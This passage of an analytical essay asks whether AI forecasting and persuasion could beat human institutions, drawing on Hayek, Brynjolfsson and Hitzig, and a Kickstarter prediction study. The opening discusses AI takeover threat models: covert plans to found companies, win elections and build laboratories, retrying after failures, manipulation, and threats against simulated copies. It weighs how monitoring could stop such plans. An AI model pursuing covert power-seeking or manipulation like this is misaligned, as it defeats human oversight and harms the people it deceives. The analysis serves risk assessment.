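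Even without chaos, the plan would probably fail because the chances of error compound. If it requires 20 people to react in particular ways, and the AI predicts each reaction correctly 90% of the time, all 20 predictions will be right only 12% of the time. If the AI can notice when a step fails and retry it once, with the same chance of success, each step works 99% of the time and the whole plan works 82% of the time.

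Retrying is only useful if the AI survives its failures. If there is a 50% chance after each failed attempt that somebody discovers the plan and stops it, the plan works about 34% of the time, even with unlimited retries. Monitoring can therefore do more to stop such a plan than unpredictability does.

Stories in which an AI copies somebody's brain into a computer and tests thousands of messages on the copy also look doubtful. According to AI Impacts, where neural activity is chaotic, small errors in a simulation typically become large in less than a second. The copy would soon behave differently from the person. The same problem weakens stories in which an AI threatens to torture exact copies of someone unless she obeys. But most manipulation does not need such copies. The AI that out-persuaded elite debaters did so by making many claims quickly, and con artists need only a rough idea of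 what people want.

The arguments about chaos apply only weakly to plans whose steps an AI can check as it goes. Barak and Edelman suggest that a takeover might involve setting up companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories without anyone noticing. Each of these is uncertain, but whoever attempts them can track progress and adjust. Barak and Edelman themselves expect AI to excel at many of the skills involved, such as hacking and engineering.

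Edelman asked a commenter why an AI without superhuman foresight would be more likely to succeed than ambitious people with the same tools. Barak wrote that such an AI would be one more deceptive, power-seeking actor in a world that already has them. Anyone who expects the AI to win has to point to some other advantage, such as speed, numbers or coordination. One critic of Heninger and Johnson imagined an AI that could do the work of 10 trillion unusually clever and conscientious people, each thinking 100 times faster than a human. It would not be omniscient, and it might forecast next month's weather no better than today's meteorologists, but it would still have an enormous advantage.

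### What happens if we do this?

In most forecasting tournaments, participants predict what will happen. Someone choosing an action needs to know what will happen if she takes it, and good forecasts of the usual kind can mislead her about this.

Suppose a company wants to meet its monthly sales target. Demand is weak in half the months and strong in the other half. The company has cut prices in 80% of the weak months and 20% of the strong ones. The table gives the chance of meeting the target.

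| | Weak demand | Strong demand | All past months |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a price cut | 40% | 80% | 48% |
| Without a price cut | 30% | 70% | 62% |

A forecaster who sees only whether the company has cut its prices should put the chance of success at 48% when it has and 62% when it hasn't. Her forecasts would be perfectly calibrated and as accurate as her evidence allows. But a manager who used them to set prices would decide against a cut, even though a cut raises the chance of success by 10 points whatever the demand. Her forecasts are conditional, so they give the chance of success in months when the company happens to cut its prices. The manager needs a causal forecast, which would tell him how a cut would change that chance.

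She could get one by taking demand into account. Ten such yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which would be tedious for a person to forecast but easy for an AI. Someone still has to know which factors matter and be able to observe them. The company could also cut its prices in a random selection of shops and compare the results. Such experiments are a form of control that also produces evidence, and an AI that acts in the world could run many of them. But it could not test a coup or a war this way before attempting one.

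The near-parity of AI systems with top human forecasters is therefore weaker evidence of their ability to choose actions than it seems. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around mid-2025. They did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully understand what they were being asked. The published account gives no figures, so the size of the gap is unclear, and newer systems may have narrowed it. Experts at the institute thought that AI was still worse than the best superforecasters at these questions, but would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average intelligent person.

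Causal forecasts are harder to score, because nobody can observe what would have happened if a government or a company had acted differently. The institute's researchers are trying to address this with Freeciv, a free strategy game based on Civilization. They can return to a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see how the range of outcomes shifts. They can use this to test whether an AI confuses conditional questions with causal ones, although the game's rules, unlike those of politics, are written down.

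## Could advanced AI outthink human institutions?

People usually make important decisions through markets, ministries and firms, which pool what many people know. An AI could therefore forecast better than any single economist and still know less than the people in an economy know collectively. On ForecastBench, for example, about three quarters of the entries did no better than copying the market price.

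The classic argument that no single mind could replace such institutions comes from a dispute about central planning. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) answered socialist economists who thought a planning board with enough data could run an economy. Hayek granted that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he argued that an economy also depends on "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper makes his living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which of his machines is idle.

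This knowledge is scattered among millions of people and soon goes out of date. Much of it also stays unspoken, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi later stressed that people know more than they can put into words. Hayek thought that a planner could not get it from statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality. A factory manager who knows the national stock of roof tiles still doesn't know whether anyone nearby can deliver some tomorrow.

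Prices let people benefit from this knowledge without anyone collecting it. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a valuable new use for tin. Either way the price rises, and people who use tin start to economise. Some switch to other materials, whose prices then rise too. Tens of thousands of people adjust, although only a handful may know why tin became scarce.

Hayek allowed that one mind with all the facts could conceivably reach the same result as a market. He objected that no mind ever has them all, which puts him on the information side of the debate. A planner a thousand times cleverer, with the same statistics, would still not know that a particular steamer was sailing half-empty.

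### Could an AI collect what Hayek thought nobody could?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens the case for leaving decisions to people on the spot in two ways. It can record knowledge that used to stay in people's heads, for example by learning from transcripts of skilled workers at their jobs. It also lets a head office process far more information at once. They suggest that Walmart's headquarters, with detailed data from its tills, may now have better information about surplus stock and customers' tastes than a local shopkeeper does.

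They work this out in a model that can describe a chain of cafés. Central ownership is certain to produce more value than local ownership if

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1))

N is the number of cafés and K is the number headquarters can keep track of. When headquarters directs the cafés together, each manager's extra effort becomes λ times as valuable. α is the share of that effort's ordinary value that she could get without headquarters. With 100 cafés, an α of 0.1 and a headquarters that can follow 20 cafés, λ has to exceed 5.5. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, λ has to exceed only 1.1.

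The formula assumes that managers can hand over what they know. If they can't, the same model implies that it is better for each manager to own her café, as Hayek would have expected. The algebra shows what would follow if AI could record local knowledge, but not whether AI can record it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to Mrs. Fields Cookies, which in the 1980s used a central computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough, which biscuits to bake and when to hand out free samples. They also cite figures showing that single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from roughly half in 1977 to a third in 2007. Ordinary computers evidently moved some decisions to headquarters. But chains also grow for other reasons, such as cheaper bulk buying, and this evidence doesn't show how much further AI would centralise decisions.

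Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, an essay from an organisation that runs fellowships for technologists, answers them by name. It describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong while meeting a local businessman about extending his loan. She is reacting to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved at earlier meetings, but she couldn't list these cues if asked. The essay concedes that an AI might learn such cues from video, as self-driving cars learned a skill that Polanyi thought no textbook could teach. It replies that driving is mostly seeing and moving, while the bank manager interprets what people mean, with her own reputation at stake. Any recording would also reflect somebody's earlier decision about what to record.

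This last objection is a good one if the AI sees only the bank's spreadsheet, but much weaker if it sees and hears the whole meeting. The networks that could identify a patient's sex from a retinal photograph used details that no expert had specified. The essay also offers no test of its claim that machines cannot interpret people. A bank could test this by recording its meetings and asking both the managers and an AI to predict which borrowers will default. If adding the managers' hunches improved the AI's forecasts, the managers would know something that the AI had missed.

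Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people keep an advantage in rare situations with little data, in reading faces and in dealing with unusual tastes. They also accept that a distant controller sometimes reacts too slowly, which is why Mars rovers have to make some decisions without waiting for Earth. They expect these exceptions to shrink as AI improves.

### What people know only after they choose

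A sensor could record that a steamer is half empty, but not what a customer will decide about a product she has never seen, because that decision doesn't exist until she makes it. Buchanan based a more radical objection on this in *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* (1982). He argued that people find out what they will choose by choosing, not by consulting a complete list of preferences, so even an omniscient planner couldn't know the outcome in advance unless people have no free will.

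If he is right, nobody can be certain what a customer will do, but a forecaster needs only a good probability. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 30% chance of buying a tub of a new ice cream flavour, and decide independently. A shop that knows this can expect to sell about 300 tubs, typically give or take 14, even if every customer is free to change her mind at the counter. Asking customers what they intend to buy could improve the forecast, as asking people about their intentions did in the Dutch contest to predict births.

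With an entirely new product, the shop doesn't know the 30%. If the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 55%, it may sell 50 tubs or 550, and having many customers doesn't narrow the range. The Cosmos Institute essay gives the example of the Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979 although its own surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach. The essay argues that no amount of data on what customers said they wanted would have produced the Walkman, since people came to want it partly because it existed.

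But Morita predicted that it would sell, and he had evidence that the surveys lacked. Researchers can test whether an AI can make such predictions about new products.

### Thirty ventures and 346 managers

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) reports a contest between people and language models to predict which Kickstarter projects would raise the most money. On Kickstarter, inventors ask the public to pay for a product before they make it. The researchers chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money in the autumn of 2025 and had launched after the models' training data ended. They deposited the predictions in a public archive before the results came in.

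Both sides read the same summaries of about 500 words, which covered each project's product, team and risks. GPT-5 wrote them from the original web pages, leaving out the product's name, the money raised so far and the backers' comments. Each model then compared every pair of projects twice. The researchers recruited the 346 managers online, had each make three comparisons, and combined all of these into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper, while being filmed and without using any technology.

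The table gives the main results. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ordering, and random guessing averages 0. The last column shows the money raised by the forecaster's top five picks as a share of the money raised by the five most successful projects.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
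| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |

The figure of 0.74 somewhat overstates the models' performance, because it comes from whichever model happened to do best. The average across 19 models was 0.51, which still beats the best investor. With only 30 projects, the best model's lead over the best investor could be luck (p = 0.063), but its lead over the managers almost certainly isn't (p = 0.001). The models did slightly worse in a second contest with 26 other projects, which had no human participants for comparison.

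The managers' combined ranking is the closest thing in the study to an institution, and it looks much better in the last column. The managers were poor at ordering the many projects that raised little money, but they found the big successes about as well as the leading models did. An investor would care more about the successes, since the top five projects raised about 88% of all the money. The managers' success in finding them could be luck, because a single project accounts for about two fifths of what the top five raised.

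Because everyone received the same summaries, the models' lead can't come from extra facts about these projects. But the models had been trained on a vast amount of text about earlier products, which is also a kind of evidence. Csaszar and colleagues found that the models' accuracy correlated with their scores on an exam of expert-level reasoning, but hardly at all with their scores on a test of broad knowledge. This suggests that reasoning mattered more than broad knowledge, although 19 models from seven families is a small sample.

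The result counts against the strong form of the claim about choices. Many of the backers had not yet decided when the models made their predictions, yet the models got the order roughly right. But they were ranking ideas that other people had already invented and put on sale, which is easier than coming up with a new product like the Walkman.

The contest also took away most of the advantages an investment firm has over a group of separate individuals. The investors could not meet the founders, call a supplier or ask a colleague who had backed something similar. They were current students or recent graduates of one business school, with earlier careers in fields such as consulting and finance, so they were not the best investors in the world.

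### What institutions know and don't use

A real investment firm would have far more than a page on each venture, but institutions often make poor use of the information they have. Csaszar and colleagues summarise decades of research on how organisations spoil their own forecasts. Managers filter what they tell their superiors, office politics affects which news arrives, and colleagues come to share the same blind spots. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that passing knowledge from one person to another introduces delays and misunderstandings.

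These losses add up quickly. Suppose an engineer correctly reports whether a product will be ready on time, and the message passes through five people, each of whom has a 10% chance of reversing it. The message that reaches the chief executive is right only 66% of the time. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the engineer's report contained one bit of information, and the chief executive receives about 0.08 bits. The best Brier score she can expect is 0.22, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. An AI that read the engineer's report directly could score 0, which is perfect.

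Institutions can also fail to combine information they already have. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned headquarters that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. In August, agents in Minneapolis detained Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whose instructors had become suspicious of him. They had not seen the Phoenix memo, and senior officials did not read it until after the attacks of 11 September. A system with access to both files could have put them side by side in seconds. Connecting them looks easier in hindsight than it was, because the FBI had thousands of other leads, and the two files together did not reveal a date or a target.

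An AI with access to an organisation's records would therefore combine better information with a greater ability to use it. It could read the original reports instead of the summaries, and recognise a problem that made a project fail twelve years ago, even if everyone who worked on that project has left. If a sales director always forecasts 20% too low so that he can beat his target, the AI could correct his figures, much as an editor could correct the overconfident forecaster of parliamentary bills. A board with two hours to discuss 300 pages has little time to do any of this.

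But records contain only what people chose to write down. Staff who know that an AI reads everything may voice their doubts only in person, and the sales director may learn to promise 40% too little. The AI's corrections would be wrong until it learned each new habit.

### Winning with equally good forecasts

An AI could also beat an institution by deciding faster, even if it forecasts no better. Suppose the market changes and two competing firms need a new strategy. Each strategy they try has a 60% chance of working and takes a week to test. One firm, run by an AI, chooses its next strategy immediately. The other needs three weeks of meetings before each attempt. Both firms will need 1.67 attempts on average, which will take the AI-run firm 1.7 weeks and the other 6.7 weeks.

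Better foresight would not let the slower firm catch up, because it would still need four weeks even if it always chose the right strategy first time. As in a laboratory, though, the AI would gain almost nothing by thinking even faster. Its speed also helps less where the law fixes how long a process takes. A regulator may have to consult the public for 90 days, and a company with a brilliant AI has to wait as long as any other.

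Running many copies of an AI also helps because together they can study more cases. Suppose 1,000 small companies are for sale and ten of them are bargains. A human team that can study 50 companies, and recognises 60% of the bargains it studies, will find 0.3 bargains on average. Enough copies of an AI with the same 60% success rate could study all 1,000 and find six on average. Twenty human teams could do the same, but a firm couldn't hire and train them within a few days.

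Copies add much less to the accuracy of a single forecast, since they tend to make the same mistakes. In the venture study, the rankings from all but the smallest GPT-5 model correlated with one another at 0.80 to 0.97. When Csaszar and colleagues combined large groups of models, the groups always did worse than the best model alone. A blind spot that all the copies share could also do damage in a thousand places at once, whereas a thousand managers would probably make more varied mistakes.

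Being able to copy an AI also changes what Hayek's argument implies. He thought many decisions had to be left to the "man on the spot", since only he knew the local circumstances. An AI could have a copy in each place, watching one warehouse or ship and immediately telling the other copies what it learned. Knowledge would still be local in Hayek's sense, but the person who used to have it might no longer be needed.

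In text conversations about politics, an AI was more persuasive than elite debaters. When researchers slowed it to human speed, it lost its advantage over the debaters who had been coached. This is direct evidence that speed can decide a contest, at least between individuals. Nobody has published a comparable test of an AI against a whole institution.

### Who can see the private information?

Whether an AI could outthink a particular institution depends heavily on the AI's access to what the institution's members know. An outside system might predict a company's sales well from public data, then get them badly wrong because the largest customer cancelled an order by telephone that morning.

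Bridgewater, the investment firm where researchers built AIA Forecaster, has tried to combine AI with its own knowledge. Reuters' *Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines launches an open-weight AI model* (2026) reports that the firm adapted Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and said its version outperformed top proprietary models at lower cost. According to Inc. Russia, the firm used its internal data and expertise to train the model. It scored 84.7% on tests of financial reasoning and cost about a fourteenth as much to run as the models it beat.

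If the result holds up, private information made up for a weaker starting model. But staff from Bridgewater and Thinking Machines, the startup that supplied the tools, ran the tests, and no outsider has checked them. The tests also measured financial reasoning rather than the accuracy of forecasts. Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* repeats Hayek's argument and names chess and mathematics as exceptions where intelligence alone is enough. This view may be right, but the company has a commercial interest in it because it profits when customers adapt models to their private data.

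Firms may give away private knowledge by using AI. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, has said that firms using closed models pay money for them and also give up the knowledge revealed in their questions and corrections. An AI company that served thousands of firms, under contracts that let it learn from all of them, might gather more of the business knowledge scattered among firms than anyone has before.

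The capability side should concede that even a superintelligence would often lose to people who already know the answer if it can't access their information. If an AI does get that access, Hayek's argument would cover much less than it used to, which the information side should accept. It would still apply to choices people haven't made and things nobody has recorded. A reader of the Cosmos Institute essay replied that its arguments rule out a completely planned economy, but not one that is dramatically more centralised than today's.

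### Do institutions have comparable AI?

Barak and Edelman expected human leaders with AI tools to be able to compete with firms made up entirely of AI. Goldfarb's *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a response to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, gives an economic reason to expect such tools to spread. Goldfarb points out that much unspoken knowledge is at headquarters rather than in the branches. A franchise's head office knows about marketing and supply chains, while the local café follows a manual. If AI can extract that knowledge too, a café owner could forecast demand and manage her stock as well as a large chain does, and may no longer need the chain.

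By 2000 more than 90% of large American workplaces used the internet for basic services, and by late 2024 about 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI. Goldfarb notes that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason why more powerful AI would spread less widely. Expensive hardware or safety restrictions could limit its spread. The company that develops a new system also has it first, and a short head start matters more if AI acts quickly.

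Even equal tools may not produce equal results. In the venture study, averaging the best investor's ranking with the best model's gave a correlation of 0.67, below the model's own 0.74. Letting a committee adjust every AI forecast could therefore make an institution's forecasts slower and less accurate. Csaszar and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kanis and colleagues, in which using a language model changed how broadly people thought about a strategic decision but did not necessarily improve their predictions, especially under time pressure. On these figures, an institution benefits fully only if it leaves the AI's forecast unchanged where the AI is better. People would still have to judge which forecasts those are, and the venture study does not cover decisions whose outcome depends on how well the firm carries them out.

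If institutions have comparable AI and act on it, the capability side should concede that AI and human institutions are no longer competing in the usual sense. The winner would be whoever had better private information, more computing power or more freedom to act. But institutions without such AI can't rely on their size for protection, and people in institutions that have it may contribute less and less to their institution's judgement. The information side should concede both points.

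### What if people know that an AI is predicting them?

Kickstarter's backers had no reason to make their choices hard to predict. Csaszar and colleagues say an important next test is in settings where competitors and regulators react. If investors began to screen ventures with Gemini, founders would soon rewrite their pitches to score better with it, and its predictions would probably get worse.

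An opponent can also make itself unpredictable on purpose. Suppose a customs service can guard only one of two ports each day, and smugglers use an AI to predict which. An unguarded shipment is worth £9 million at the large port and £3 million at the small one.

| How the service chooses | Smugglers' average daily gain |
|---|---|
| Always guards the large port | £3 million |
| Guards the large port three days in four, on a fixed rota | £4.5 million |
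| Tosses two coins each morning and guards the small port only if both land heads | £2.25 million |

Each port is guarded equally often under the rota and under the coin tosses. The AI can learn the rota, so the smugglers always use the unguarded port, which is the small one on three days and the large one on the fourth. When the guards are sent by coin toss, the AI can't predict where they will be, and the smugglers average £2.25 million whichever port they use. A more intelligent AI would do no better, because the customs service has created an information limit by choosing at random. The service still loses something every day because it has too few guards.

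The capability side should therefore concede that a good record of predicting people who aren't paying attention may not last once they are, and that some opponents can limit how much any intelligence gains by predicting them. The information side should concede that this defence has drawbacks and has to start in time. People must first notice that someone is exploiting their habits, and a ministry may take a year to change a rule that an AI learned to exploit in an afternoon. Many institutions can't act at random at all. Citizens expect courts and tax offices to treat like cases alike and follow published rules, which an AI could study to find ways around them.
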